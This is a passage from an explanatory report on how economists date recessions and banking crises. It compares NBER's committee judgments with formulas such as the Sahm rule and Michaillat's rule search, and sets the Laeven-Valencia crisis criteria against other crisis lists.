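The American committee publishes its evidence, its reasoning and the names of the members who took part, but not votes or dissenting opinions, so critics cannot see exactly how it reached its decision. The disagreement in 2010 became known because Frankel and Gordon's views were public. The committee does make its data easy to check. Its 2008 announcement listed the sources and described the calculations needed to reproduce each series. Ten days later the committee switched to a better measure of sales, explained the change, and reported that the date stayed the same.

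The committee's weighting of economic indicators is harder to defend. In November 2001 the committee gave "relatively little weight" to GDP because the figures are quarterly and subject to large revisions. Less than two years later it called GDP "the single best measure" of economic activity. Both statements can be reasonable, since the first was about choosing a month and the second was mainly about whether the economy was in recession at all. But without written weights, an outsider cannot rule out that the committee first settled on a date and then favored the series that supported it. The committee says it relies on judgment so that it can apply the same concept to very different episodes and keep the dates comparable over time.

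Romer and Romer accept that judgment is necessary, but they would change the committee's practice in four ways. Most importantly, they suggest defining a recession as a large and rapid rise in economic slack, the gap between what an economy could normally produce and what it actually produces. Unemployment above its normal rate is one sign of slack.

The two definitions usually agree in the United States, where normal output has grown steadily, but they can disagree in a country that grows slowly. Japan had four episodes between 2012 and 2018 in which falling GDP might have suggested a recession. Unemployment did not rise in any of them, and only one, a sharp drop in the second quarter of 2014, stood out from normal fluctuations. Under the new definition, NBER might also have to remove the 1945 recession from its list for the United States. GDP fell by 12.3 percent from 1945 to 1946 as war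 production ended, but many people left the labor force, and unemployment rose only from 1.1 to 4.0 percent.

NBER's current explanation of its methods partly answers Romer and Romer. Unemployment is a poor guide to when economic activity peaks or bottoms out. It can start to rise while the economy is still growing, as it did in 2007, and it kept rising for 15 months after the trough of March 1991. But Romer and Romer argue that activity may be the wrong thing to date, and the European committee already partly shares their approach. In 2023 it described a recession as an episode in which output falls below its potential.

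Second, they propose re-examining all the dates since the Great Depression with better data and consistent criteria. They expect most changes to be small. The start of the Great Recession is one candidate for revision, because their statistical model gave only a 21 percent probability that the economy was in recession in the first quarter of 2008. Third, they would revise the dates from before the Depression or list them separately. NBER based those dates largely on written accounts of business conditions and on a few indexes that measured departures from a trend, so those dates are not comparable with modern ones.

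Finally, Romer and Romer would reduce the role of judgment. They recommend giving some weight to statistical models, publishing rough numbers for words such as "significant", and naming the most reliable series with approximate weights. NBER had not adopted these proposals by October 2025, when it last revised its explanation and still described "no fixed rule" for the weights. Rough guidelines would still allow exceptions. The committee could have called the two-month collapse of 2020 a recession, but it would have had to explain why it treated that case differently.

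## Can a formula call recessions as well as a committee?

Romer and Romer wanted NBER to give some weight to statistical models, and economists have developed many. A formula can be applied as soon as the data arrive, and anyone can check the result, so it could address the two main complaints about the committee, that it is slow and that outsiders cannot see how it weighs the evidence. In a replay of past recessions, one recent formula first signals a recession about five months before the committee announces it. But in 2024, that formula and most of the alternatives would have signaled a recession that did not happen.

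### Finding peaks and troughs in one series

In 1971 Gerhard Bry and Charlotte Boschan published a computer procedure that imitated the way NBER's researchers picked turning points by hand. It works on monthly data, and it begins by smoothing the series and replacing outliers, according to Estima's *BRYBOSCHAN Procedure*, a software manual. Don Harding and Adrian Pagan adapted it to quarterly data in 2002. *The Australian Business Cycle* (2005), a paper from Australia's central bank, sets out the quarterly steps:

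1. Mark a quarter as a possible peak if output is higher than in the two quarters before it and the two after it. Mark it as a possible trough if output is lower than in all four.
2. Make peaks and troughs alternate. If two peaks come in a row, keep the higher one, and if two troughs come in a row, keep the lower one.
3. Delete any phase or cycle that is too short. A phase is a single rise or fall, and a cycle runs from peak to peak or from trough to trough.

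The usual minimums are two quarters for a phase and five for a cycle, the default settings in RDocumentation's *BBQ*, the guide to one version of the program. Here is the procedure at work on an invented series:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 97 | 99 | 103 | 100 | 101 | 104 | 102 | 100 | 101 | 103 | 106 | 102 | 105 | 108 |
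| After step 1 | | | peak | | | peak | | trough | | | peak | trough | | |
| After step 2 | | | | | | peak | | trough | | | peak | trough | | |
| After step 3 | | | | | | peak | | trough | | | | | | |

The dip in quarter 4 does not count as a trough, because output was lower in quarter 2. That leaves two peaks in a row, and step 2 drops the lower one. Step 3 deletes the fall from quarter 11 to quarter 12 because it lasted only one quarter. The result is a single recession, with its peak in quarter 6 and its trough in quarter 8.

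Output fell by 4 points both in the recession that the formula kept and in the fall that step 3 deleted. A deeper fall in quarter 12 would have made no difference, since none of the steps depends on depth. A monthly formula that required phases of at least five months would have deleted the two-month recession of 2020, which the NBER committee accepted because the collapse was so deep and widespread.

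The procedure also works poorly for real-time calls. It needs two quarters of data after a peak to identify it, and later figures can still overturn the result. After quarter 5 of the invented series, it would have identified a peak in quarter 3, but that peak would have disappeared by quarter 8. Because the procedure handles one series at a time, applying it to the committee's six monthly series would produce six sets of dates that the user would still have to combine.

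### Estimating the probability of a hidden state

The economist James Hamilton took a different approach in 1989. A Markov-switching model assumes that the economy is always in one of two hidden states, and estimates the probability of each from the growth figures. The basic equation is

yₜ = μ(Sₜ) + εₜ

Here yₜ is growth in quarter t, and Sₜ is the hidden state, either expansion or recession. The average growth rate in that state is μ(Sₜ), and εₜ is random noise. The model also includes the chance of moving from expansion to recession and the chance of staying in recession. A computer looks for the values that best fit the whole series, without needing a list of past recessions.

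Suppose that growth averages 1 percent a quarter in expansions and −0.5 percent in recessions, with noise of standard deviation 0.75 percentage points. An expansion has a 5 percent chance of turning into a recession each quarter, and a recession has a 75 percent chance of continuing. If the probability of recession last quarter was 20 percent, then the probability for this quarter, before any new data, is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 19 percent.

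The new figure then shows growth of −0.5 percent. That is exactly average for a recession but two standard deviations below average for an expansion, so it is about 7.4 times as likely in a recession. The probability rises to

0.19 × 7.4 / (0.19 × 7.4 + 0.81) ≈ 0.63

A second quarter with the same growth would raise the probability of recession to 88 percent. An analyst who announces a recession at 50 percent would do so after the first bad quarter, while one who waits for 80 percent would do so after the second. The choice of threshold depends on whether a false alarm or a delay would do more harm, which the equation doesn't measure.

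The Great Recession was a hard test for these models. Drawing on a review by Hamilton, Michaillat (2025) reports in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* that two Markov-switching models signaled the recession in January 2009, a month after the committee had announced it. One model used GDP and the other used four monthly indicators. A model based on interest rates did worse, putting the probability of recession at 50 percent in April 2007 and at 0.1 percent in August 2008, when the recession was in its eighth month. Part of the problem is that models using GDP have to rely on early, unrevised figures.

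### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, wanted a recession signal that could trigger government payments. In her 2019 proposal, *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, she argued that the government should pay people automatically early in a recession instead of waiting for Congress to design a program. In 2008, the Internal Revenue Service had estimated it would need 60 days just to program its systems after lawmakers settled the details.

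Her trigger uses only the unemployment rate, which comes out every month and hardly changes afterward. It signals the start of a recession when the average rate over three months is at least 0.50 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months. Sahm, in *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, publishes the readings as they stood at the time, and they show how the rule reached its cutoff in July 2024:

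| 2024 | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate (percent) | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Three-month average | | | 4.00 | 4.13 |
| Lowest average in previous 12 months | | | 3.57 | 3.60 |
| Rise (percentage points) | | | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The July average is (4.0 + 4.1 + 4.3) / 3, or 4.13. Subtracting the earlier low of 3.60 gives 0.53, just above the threshold.

Sahm did not believe the signal, and on the day it came, *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) quoted her view that "this time really could be different". Fortune (2024) reported her explanation a few days later. Unemployment can rise because employers want fewer workers, as happens in a recession, or because more people start looking for work. The rule cannot distinguish between the two, and immigration had recently added many job seekers.

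Before the rule triggered, Sahm had already said that immigration might cause a false alarm, as the blogger New Deal democrat (2024) noted in July. She therefore did not invent this explanation afterward to dismiss a warning she disliked. She still took the reading seriously, writing in a column quoted in *Claudia Sahm on the risk of recession* that the risk of recession was elevated and that this strengthened the case for cutting interest rates.

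No recession followed. Sahm said so the next April in *An Interview With Claudia Sahm* (Krugman, 2025), and NBER has still not dated a recession after 2020. The indicator stood at 0.00 in September 2026 (Sahm, *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*).

If Congress had adopted the automatic payments Sahm proposed, the false alarm would have triggered payments of 0.7 percent of GDP in the first year, or roughly $200 billion in 2024. But she had also described a more cautious version, in which Congress would agree on the size and form of the payments in advance and, once the rule triggered, vote on whether to send them. In August 2024 that vote would have given lawmakers a chance to consider the immigration argument, and agreeing on the details in advance would still have saved time in a real recession.

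### Searching for a better rule

Sahm told Krugman that there was "nothing magical" about the half-point cutoff, which fits past recessions in the United States. Michaillat used a computer to search for a better rule among a very large number of them. He added a second series, the job vacancy rate, because vacancies fall in recessions while unemployment rises, and because the two figures now come from separate surveys whose errors are unlikely to coincide.

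He builds each indicator by making four choices:

- how to smooth the monthly figures (22 options)
- how many months to look back for the lowest unemployment and the highest vacancies (18 options)
- whether to measure the change since then in percentage points, in percent or somewhere in between (11 options)
- how to combine the unemployment and vacancy changes (22 options)

Multiplying these gives 95,832 indicators, including the one behind the Sahm rule. Michaillat then tries 10,000 cutoffs for each, or about 958 million rules. He keeps only the "perfect" ones, which detect every recession NBER has dated since 1929 and give no false alarms.

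Perfect rules still differ in how early they signal a recession and how consistent their timing is. In the first version of the paper, *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* (2025), Michaillat used slightly different indicators and data through 2021, and found more than two million perfect rules. For each one, he calculated the average delay between the start of a recession and the signal, and the standard deviation of that delay. He was interested in the rules on the "frontier", which no other rule could beat on one measure without doing worse on the other. A government could choose an earlier but less consistent rule from the frontier if it needs time to prepare, or a later and steadier one if it can act quickly.

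Michaillat (2025), in *Recession Detection Along the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, averaged the seven frontier rules whose delays had a standard deviation below three months. These rules detected past recessions an average of 2.2 months after they started. Their average gave a 71 percent probability that the United States was in a recession in May 2025. That July, Michaillat wrote that the conditions characteristic of a recession were "already here". If this turned out to be wrong, he said, he would throw out the rules that had given the false alarm, retrain the algorithm, and conclude that detecting recessions from labor market data "is harder than we previously thought".

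NBER has not dated a recession in 2025, and in October 2026 Michaillat published a rewritten paper, as he had promised. In it, he treats the labor market slowdown of 2023 and 2024 as a false alarm that any perfect rule must avoid. Only 1,028 of the 95,832 indicators can now produce a perfect rule, and none of those uses unemployment alone.

Immigration may have pushed the Sahm rule over its threshold, as Sahm argues, but it cannot be the only reason so many rules failed together. A related rule by Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez takes the smaller of two changes, the rise in unemployment and the fall in vacancies. It gives a signal only when both are large, so an influx of job seekers would not trigger it by itself. Yet it also gave a false alarm, because employers were cutting back on hiring. Vacancies fell from about two per unemployed person in 2022 to about one by 2024. Michaillat argues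 that the labor market was cooling from an extreme high and never became weak.

### Early calls and correct calls

The rewritten paper also changes how Michaillat chooses among perfect rules. He gives each rule two cutoffs. The lower one is the highest level the indicator has reached without a recession, and the upper one is the highest level it has reached in every recession. The probability of recession rises from 0 to 100 percent between them. For the rule he now uses, the cutoffs are 0.47 and 0.53 percentage points, so a reading of 0.50 means a probability of 50 percent. This partly answers the policy group Employ America, which objected that people were treating readings below the Sahm cutoff as safe and readings above it as dangerous.

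Michaillat then compared 34 methods of choosing rules. He tested each on seven past episodes, six with recessions and one without, using only data from before the episode to choose the rules. The seven methods that favored the earliest first warnings came last. The most extreme of them would have given recession probabilities near 100 percent throughout 2023 and 2024, adding up to 23 months of false alarm out of 24. The best method chose the rule whose recession probability reached 100 percent soonest in past recessions.

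Michaillat also tested the algorithm over the whole period in which the committee has dated recessions, updating the algorithm as each episode ended. The table shows how many months after the start of each recession the algorithm's warnings and the committee's announcement came. He counts from the month after the peak, so the committee's delays are a month shorter than when counted from the peak.

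| Recession began | First warning | 100 percent probability | NBER announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| August 1981 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| August 1990 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| April 2001 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| January 2008 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| March 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

The algorithm's first warnings came an average of 5.2 months before the committee's announcements, but it reached a 100 percent probability of recession only 1.5 months before them. In the recession that began in 1981, it got there five months after the committee. This suggests that most of the committee's delay in naming a peak comes from uncertainty about the economy, which also affects a formula. The committee has never given a false alarm, while the algorithm first warned of a recession in October 2023 and reached 100 percent in July 2024, the month whose data triggered the Sahm rule.

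### The committee's dates as the answer key

Michaillat counts a rule as correct when it agrees with NBER. This test can show that a formula predicts the committee's decisions, but not that it defines recessions better than the committee does. If the committee has misjudged an episode, a rule with a perfect score will repeat the mistake.

The test is partly circular, because some of the agreement between the formulas and the committee comes from their use of related data. Michaillat points out that the committee does not use the unemployment or vacancy rate to date recessions, so agreement is not guaranteed. But the household survey that measures unemployment also provides one of the committee's six monthly series, and payroll employment, one of the two series the committee weighs most heavily, usually falls when unemployment rises.

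Markov-switching models are less open to the charge because they can find recessions without being given a list of past dates. Hamilton's original model used only the growth of US output, and its recession dates were close to NBER's. This is evidence that the committee's dates reflect real changes in the economy and not just the committee's habits.

Michaillat answers that his algorithm would work with any list of recessions, including a revised one. It would, but a different list might lead it to choose different rules, and someone would still have to write the list. Romer and Romer's definition, based on slack, would at least exclude the slowdown of 2023 and 2024, as NBER does, because by Michaillat's estimate unemployment stayed below the full-employment rate in both years.

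The episode also shows the value of recording near misses. The slowdown ruled out about a third of the indicators that had been perfect until then, more than any recession since the early 1980s had. NBER never announced that the slowdown was not a recession, so Michaillat had to infer it from the committee's silence. The European committee's public statements about doubtful downturns would give a designer of formulas more information.

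### Fitting a rule to fifteen recessions

A search through 958 million rules for ones that match 15 recessions may overfit, meaning it may pick rules that match coincidences in past data and then fail on new data. Michaillat tested for this in 2025 by using the algorithm to detect 15 events unrelated to the labor market, the deaths of US first ladies between 1929 and 2021. The standard deviation of its errors was more than 40 years, compared with less than two months for recessions.

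The result rules out the worst possibility, that such a large search could match any list of dates. Passing that test is not hard, though, because unemployment and vacancies clearly contain information about recessions. The harder question is whether a cutoff that separated past recessions from past slowdowns will do so next time. The 2025 version had also passed a test that looked tougher. Michaillat trained it on data that ended in 1964, 1984 or 2004, and each time it caught all the later recessions through 2021 without a false alarm. But those three versions put the probability of a recession in May 2025 at 25, 83 and 58 percent.

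His current rule has very little room for error. Its indicator rose to 0.47 percentage points in the slowdown and 0.53 in the mildest recession since 1929, so the cutoff has to fall between those values. Before the slowdown, the range of workable cutoffs was three times as wide. A slightly sharper slowdown or a slightly milder recession would leave no cutoff that works. AI companies would have an even harder time fitting a rule this way, because they have only a handful of past threshold crossings and disagree about some of them.

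The best evidence against overfitting comes from testing a rule on recessions that happened after the data used to choose it. The rule that the algorithm would have chosen in 1978, after only nine recessions, detects all six that followed, with a first warning one month after the start on average. It also handles the 2023–2024 slowdown better than later rules do, since its recession probability never exceeds 42 percent. However, it takes 7.8 months to reach 100 percent, longer than the committee takes to make an announcement. Michaillat acknowledges that he knew the whole history before he designed the algorithm, so even this test is not quite the same as a prediction.

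### Other periods and other countries

Defenders of simple rules can reply that anyone can test them on data their designers did not use, but the Sahm rule does poorly on that test. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019), a summary of the proposal, reported that the rule would have caught every US recession in the previous 50 years without a false alarm. Sikand and Zhang's *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) lists earlier false alarms, in 1934, 1947 and 1959.

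The broadest test abroad, reported in OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026), covers 32 countries. Because unemployment moves differently in each, the researchers gave every country the cutoff that best balanced false alarms against misses. An alert counted as correct if a recession began within a year before or after it. Even so, 37 percent of the 154 alerts were false alarms, and the rule missed 31 percent of recessions. Nearly half of the correct alerts came more than a month after the recession began.

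Results varied widely, and in ten countries the rule missed no recessions. Some of the errors may come from the recession dates used to test the rule, since the researchers relied on the two-quarter rule for countries that have no dating committee. Michaillat cites this research as evidence that such rules "work well in other countries too", but the underlying working paper, *Can the Sahm rule indicator signal recession in OECD countries*, concludes that the indicator "cannot reliably assess current economic conditions" and recommends using it alongside others.

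A formula's accuracy in Japan depends heavily on refitting it. Unemployment there barely moves, and the OECD researchers set the cutoff at 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. With the American cutoff, Sikand and Zhang found that the Sahm rule caught only 4 of Japan's 11 recessions between 1970 and 2021. They then ran Michaillat's search on Japanese unemployment and vacancies, and the rules they selected caught all 11 without a false alarm, with an average delay of almost zero. But they selected those rules for fitting the same 11 recessions, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the rules will catch the next one. A formula could still be more useful in Japan than in the United States, because the Japanese government's research institute takes more than two years on average to announce that a recession has begun.

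## How do economists decide that a banking crisis has happened?

No committee dates banking crises the way NBER's dates US recessions. Several groups of economists keep lists of crises, and researchers have to choose among them. Some lists rely mainly on what governments did to help banks. Others rely on what happened to particular banks, what observers wrote at the time, or how far bank shares fell.

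Luc Laeven of the European Central Bank and Fabian Valencia of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) keep one of the most widely used lists of banking crises. They apply a rule with numerical cutoffs but also use a good deal of judgment.

### Three measures out of six

Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, set two conditions for a systemic banking crisis, meaning one that affects a country's banking system as a whole. The system must show significant signs of distress, such as bank runs, heavy losses or liquidations. The authorities must also intervene significantly in response, which means using at least three of these six measures:

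| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Deposit freeze or bank holiday | Any restriction on withdrawals, or a temporary closure of banks |
| Nationalization | The government takes over a systemically important bank, or a majority stake in one |
| Restructuring costs | The government spends at least 3 percent of GDP, mostly on new capital for banks |
| Liquidity support | Emergency lending exceeds 5 percent of deposits and liabilities to nonresidents, and is more than double its level before the crisis |
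| Guarantees | The government guarantees all of the banks' liabilities, or some that are not deposits; a higher limit on deposit insurance does not count |
| Asset purchases | The authorities buy assets from banks worth at least 5 percent of GDP |

Severe losses alone are enough. A country qualifies if bad loans exceed 20 percent of all loans after at least doubling in three years, if banks with at least 20 percent of the system's assets close, or if restructuring costs exceed 5 percent of GDP. An earlier edition, *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2013), gives the example of Latvia in 1995, where banks with 40 percent of the financial system's assets closed but the government intervened little.

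Laeven and Valencia say that their cutoffs are "based on judgment". Three of the six measures (deposit freezes, nationalizations and guarantees) have no numerical cutoff. Metrick and Schmelzing (2021) point out in *Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space* that a country that used those three could join the list without meeting any numerical cutoff.

Laeven and Valencia explain in the 2013 edition that they require three measures to avoid counting precautions as crises. In 2008 several governments lent heavily to banks and guaranteed their debts as a precaution. Seventeen countries met the rule in the wave of 2007 to 2011. If two measures had been enough, another eight countries would have qualified, including France, Italy and Sweden.

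The percentage cutoffs usually matter less, because most countries on the list used several measures. Germany never spent 3 percent of GDP on restructuring, but it qualified through other measures. The cutoff mattered more in Spain. Spanish banks were in trouble from 2008, but Spain did not meet the rule until 2011, when restructuring costs passed 3 percent of GDP and became the third measure. With a cutoff of 1 percent, it would have met the rule in 2009. The list gives 2008 as the start of the crisis, but nobody applying the rule at the time could have confirmed it before 2011.

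Laeven and Valencia also checked their dates against a cruder test, which picks out the year before GDP shrinks and credit growth slows. It matched 62 of their 147 crises, including 18 of the 24 in advanced economies, where the data are better. It also picked out 545 other country-years. Some of these belong to crises already on the list, and others may be ordinary recessions, which also reduce output and lending. The check therefore supports the dates for advanced economies but shows little about whether the list is complete.

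### From a word search to a list

Before applying the rule, Laeven and Valencia have to find events that might meet it. For the 2026 edition, they used a computer to search IMF country reports published between 2017 and 2025 for about 250 words and phrases, ranging from specific terms such as "deposit freeze" to general ones such as "bank" and "recovery". Such a broad search probably brings up many countries with healthy banks, but a false alarm at this stage only adds some reading. Laeven and Valencia then read the reports on the shortlisted countries, along with news articles and central bank documents, and decided each case by hand.

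The update added 13 episodes, for a total of 164. Ten of the new episodes met the definition. The other three (Nicaragua in 2018, Vietnam in 2022 and Sri Lanka in 2023) are borderline cases, in which some indicators approached or crossed the cutoffs but the country did not meet the full definition. The total includes borderline cases, so researchers who want only full crises have to exclude them.

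The borderline label is useful partly because it shows readers which classifications were close, and later evidence can change them. In the 2013 edition, Portugal and Slovenia were borderline cases for 2008, with two measures each. The 2026 edition puts their restructuring costs at about 11 and 10 percent of GDP and treats both as full crises.

Eight of the new episodes began between 2014 and 2016, according to the paper's list of additions. The 2018 edition, *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited* (Laeven and Valencia, 2018), covered the years up to 2017 but included none of them. It listed only four crises that had started since 2011, in Cyprus, Guinea-Bissau, Moldova and Ukraine.

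The new search method, adopted partly to miss fewer cases, is one likely reason for the delay. Another is that many of these crises developed slowly. Oil prices fell sharply from late 2014, and borrowers in countries such as Angola and Chad gradually stopped repaying their loans. In eight of the ten full crises, bad loans eventually passed 20 percent of all loans, but such a peak can come years after the trouble starts, so some of the evidence may not have existed in 2018.

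The start dates of these slow crises are still uncertain. Laeven and Valencia date Angola's crisis to 2015 in one table and 2016 in another, Ghana's to 2015 and 2017, and the Republic of Congo's to 2018 and 2017. The delay is also a reason to be careful with the latest years on any such list, because economists may not yet have thoroughly examined the years that show no crises.

### The bank failures of March 2023

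Two sets of bank failures in 2023 were hard to classify under the rule. In the United States, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits, on March 9. The bank failed, followed by Signature Bank within days and First Republic in May. Together the three held 2 percent of US bank deposits. The Federal Reserve created a new lending facility, and the authorities protected all depositors at the first two banks, including those with balances above the deposit insurance limit.

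None of this met any of the six measures. Liquidity support peaked at about 1 percent of US bank liabilities, the guarantees applied to particular banks rather than the whole system, and the government spent nothing on restructuring. Laeven and Valencia conclude that early action kept the runs from spreading.

Credit Suisse was a closer case. It held 14.2 percent of the assets of the Swiss banking sector and was important enough to threaten banks abroad. The Swiss central bank lent it 168 billion francs in emergency support, around a fifth of the country's GDP, and the government guaranteed up to 9 billion francs to help the rival bank UBS take over Credit Suisse. Laeven and Valencia put the liquidity support at 4.5 percent of the banking system's liabilities, just below the 5 percent cutoff, and decided this was not a systemic crisis.

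The 4.5 percent figure is a share of all banking liabilities, while the rule counts only deposits and liabilities to nonresidents. The same lending would be a larger share of that smaller total, possibly more than 5 percent. But this would not have changed the result, because liquidity support is only one measure and the rule requires three. Even if the guarantee to UBS also counted, Switzerland would have had only two.

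It is harder to see why the list doesn't include Switzerland in 2023 as a borderline case. It includes Sri Lanka, where liquidity support peaked at 2.4 percent and only one of the six measures was recorded, a five-day bank holiday. Credit Suisse seems at least as strong a candidate under the paper's own description of a borderline case. Even when a rule sets exact cutoffs for crises, whoever keeps the list can still have discretion over near misses.

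### Should a crisis count if quick action prevented it?

Laeven and Valencia don't count crises that were prevented. They want to study crises that affected a whole banking system, and they set high cutoffs to exclude precautionary measures. If they included the American failures of 2023, their estimate of what a typical crisis costs would include an event that did little damage to the wider economy. It is also hard to know whether a crisis was prevented, because the runs might have stopped at three banks without help.

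The reason to count prevented crises is that researchers otherwise can't learn how to prevent them. Suppose ten governments face similar bank runs. Five immediately guarantee deposits, which stops the run in four cases, and the other five wait and suffer a crisis. A list of crises would include all five governments that waited but only one that acted immediately. A researcher using that list would find that every immediate guarantee ended in a crisis, although four out of five worked.

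With this problem in mind, Metrick and Schmelzing built a database of 1,946 government interventions, dating from the year 33, during a Roman financial crisis, to 2019. Their 456 "canonical" crises are all those on at least one of four major lists, including Laeven and Valencia's. They grouped the 768 interventions they found at other times into 455 "candidate crises". Some may be crises that earlier researchers overlooked, and others may be crises that governments stopped.

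The candidates seem to have been milder on average but still harmful. Metrick and Schmelzing added up how far GDP per person fell below its earlier trend over five years and compared the total with ordinary years. The shortfall was 17.6 percent of a year's GDP for canonical crises and 9.2 percent for candidates. This does not show that intervention halved the damage, because the candidates may have been less serious to begin with, and a downturn may have caused the banks' problems.

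Metrick and Schmelzing do not claim that all their candidates were crises, and their threshold for inclusion is low. An intervention in an advanced economy since 1946 qualifies if it cost at least $50 million or affected a bank with at least that much in liabilities. The bank failures of 2023 came after their data end but would easily qualify. They also expect more than a hundred countries to have a candidate crisis for the pandemic. Nearly every government supported its financial system then, but the standard lists show no wave of crises.

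A yes-or-no list of crises cannot serve both people measuring damage, who should leave out prevented crises, and people comparing responses, who need to include them. It is probably best to record both actual and prevented crises and label them clearly, which may also be the right way to treat near misses in AI.

### The problem of using the response as evidence

Even for crises that nobody prevented, the government's response is an imperfect guide. Two countries can suffer the same bank losses, but only one may be able to afford a rescue. Metrick and Schmelzing found that governments were more likely to issue guarantees in countries that were richer, more democratic and less indebted. These patterns are uncertain, since many of the crises happened in the same global waves, but they suggest that a count of interventions partly measures governments' ability to intervene.

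*Identifying and dating systemic banking crises* (Chaudron and de Haan, 2014), a study for the Dutch central bank, repeats an earlier warning that dating a crisis by the government's response may put its start too late, because governments mostly step in once the crisis is already doing serious damage. A central bank may also solve a problem without any intervention that would put it on a list of crises.

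Romer and Romer (2015), in *New Evidence on the Impact of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries*, add that the size of a rescue may have little to do with how badly a crisis disrupts lending. An aggressive rescue might keep banks lending, so that borrowers hardly notice the trouble. A late one might only deal with banks that had effectively failed years earlier and whose business healthier lenders had since taken over.

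Laeven and Valencia have good reasons to use government interventions to find banking crises across the world. Governments do not rescue banks at random, so a rescue is evidence that officials saw serious trouble. Many poorer countries have no timely measure of the trouble itself, and policy can delay losses or move them from the banks to the state. The exception for severe losses also covers some countries whose governments did little. These reasons give less support for using interventions to date the start of a crisis.

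The same problem would arise if we used the date a developer adopted safeguards to decide when its AI model crossed a threshold, because a company may adopt them as a precaution, as Anthropic did in May 2025.

### Runs, closures and takeovers

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff identified banking crises by events in their 2009 book *This Time Is Different*. As Chaudron and de Haan report, an episode counts as a crisis if bank runs lead to the closure, merger or public takeover of one or more financial institutions. Without bank runs, an episode counts if the closure, merger, takeover or large-scale rescue of an important institution begins a string of similar cases.

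Reinhart and Rogoff dated banking crises by events, such as bank closures and takeovers, because they lacked good data. Many banks have no publicly traded shares, deposit figures miss crises without bank runs, and countries define bad loans differently. Historians can identify these events even for the nineteenth century, so Reinhart and Rogoff's list goes back to 1800.

The drawback is that the definition is vague, since Reinhart and Rogoff do not say how large an "important" institution is. The first criterion is also very broad. A run closed Silicon Valley Bank, so on a literal reading the United States had a banking crisis in 2023, although it fell far short of one under Laeven and Valencia's rule.

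### A scale from 0 to 15

Romer and Romer argue that financial trouble varies continuously, so classifying each episode as either a crisis (1) or not (0) hides how severe each crisis was. It also magnifies small errors. If a researcher slightly misjudges an episode near the cutoff, its value changes from 0 to 1, as if a calm year had become a full crisis.

They instead scored 24 advanced countries from 0 to 15 for every half-year from 1967 to 2007. Their only source was the *Economic Outlook*, a twice-yearly report from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. In each report they looked for signs that problems at financial institutions had made lending more difficult or expensive. They sorted these problems into five categories, each with three steps.

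| Score | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Credit disruption | Germany in late 1974, with strains in the banking system and special credit for smaller companies |
| 4–6 | Minor crisis | France in early 1996, with large provisions for bad debts but no central role in the economic outlook |
| 7–9 | Moderate crisis | Sweden in early 1993, with most major banks rapidly losing capital |
| 10–12 | Major crisis | Japan in early 1998 |
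| 13–15 | Extreme crisis | Japan in late 1998, with a breakdown in the creation of credit |

Romer and Romer think other economists' lists of crises start at roughly the moderate level on their own scale. The scale also shows differences that those lists don't show. For example, Sweden's crisis was short and moderate, while Japan's distress lasted more than a decade.

Reports written at the time also protect against hindsight. A researcher who knows that a deep recession followed may search harder for a banking crisis before it, or date the crisis earlier than anyone could have noticed it. This would make crises look more harmful than they are. But the scores can only be as good as the reports. OECD members have some influence over their coverage in the *Economic Outlook*, and a government might want to play down trouble at its banks. Romer and Romer therefore checked eight well-known crises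 against central bank reports, IMF staff reports and the Wall Street Journal, and found that these largely agreed with the OECD.

Anyone who has to act on a scale still needs a cutoff. A government that wanted to release emergency funds at a certain level of distress, for example, would have to decide whether to set the cutoff at 6 or 7. But if it published the score along with its decision, everyone could see how close the call had been.

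### Falling bank shares

Shareholders are the first to lose money when a bank makes losses, so bank share prices may show trouble before depositors panic. Baron, Verner and Xiong (2020), in *Banking Crises without Panics*, collected bank share prices in 46 countries from 1870 to 2016, many of them by hand from old newspapers. They looked for years in which a country's bank shares fell by more than 30 percent, then read historical accounts to see whether creditors had panicked and withdrawn their money.

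Many of the falls came without a panic, often because the government guaranteed the banks or regulators allowed weak ones to stay open. Even without a panic, a fall of at least 30 percent left GDP 2.9 percent lower three years later than it would otherwise have been. Spain from 1977 to 1982 is one of the main examples of a fall without a panic. Romer and Romer used OECD reports, which mentioned no financial distress there in those years.

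Share prices also give early warnings. In monthly data covering more than a hundred crises, panics began an average of seven months after bank shares had fallen by 30 percent. But the average comes only from episodes that economists already knew were crises, so it does not show how often bank shares fall that far without a crisis following.

Baron, Verner and Xiong (2018) explain in *Identifying Banking Crises*, an earlier version of the project, that a list based on share prices alone would include many false alarms. They therefore added a new crisis only if bank shares had fallen by at least 30 percent and historical records also showed bank runs or widespread failures. Like Laeven and Valencia's word search, the share prices mainly help identify possible crises to investigate.

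Using share prices to identify crises works only in countries with a stock market and good records. Laeven and Valencia decided against it because they wanted one rule for rich and poor countries.

### How far the lists disagree

Chaudron and de Haan compared Laeven and Valencia's list with Reinhart and Rogoff's and with an older one by Gerard Caprio and colleagues, which relies heavily on expert judgment. For the 99 countries on all three lists, they classified each year from 1976 to 2004 as a crisis year or not, a total of 2,871 country-years.

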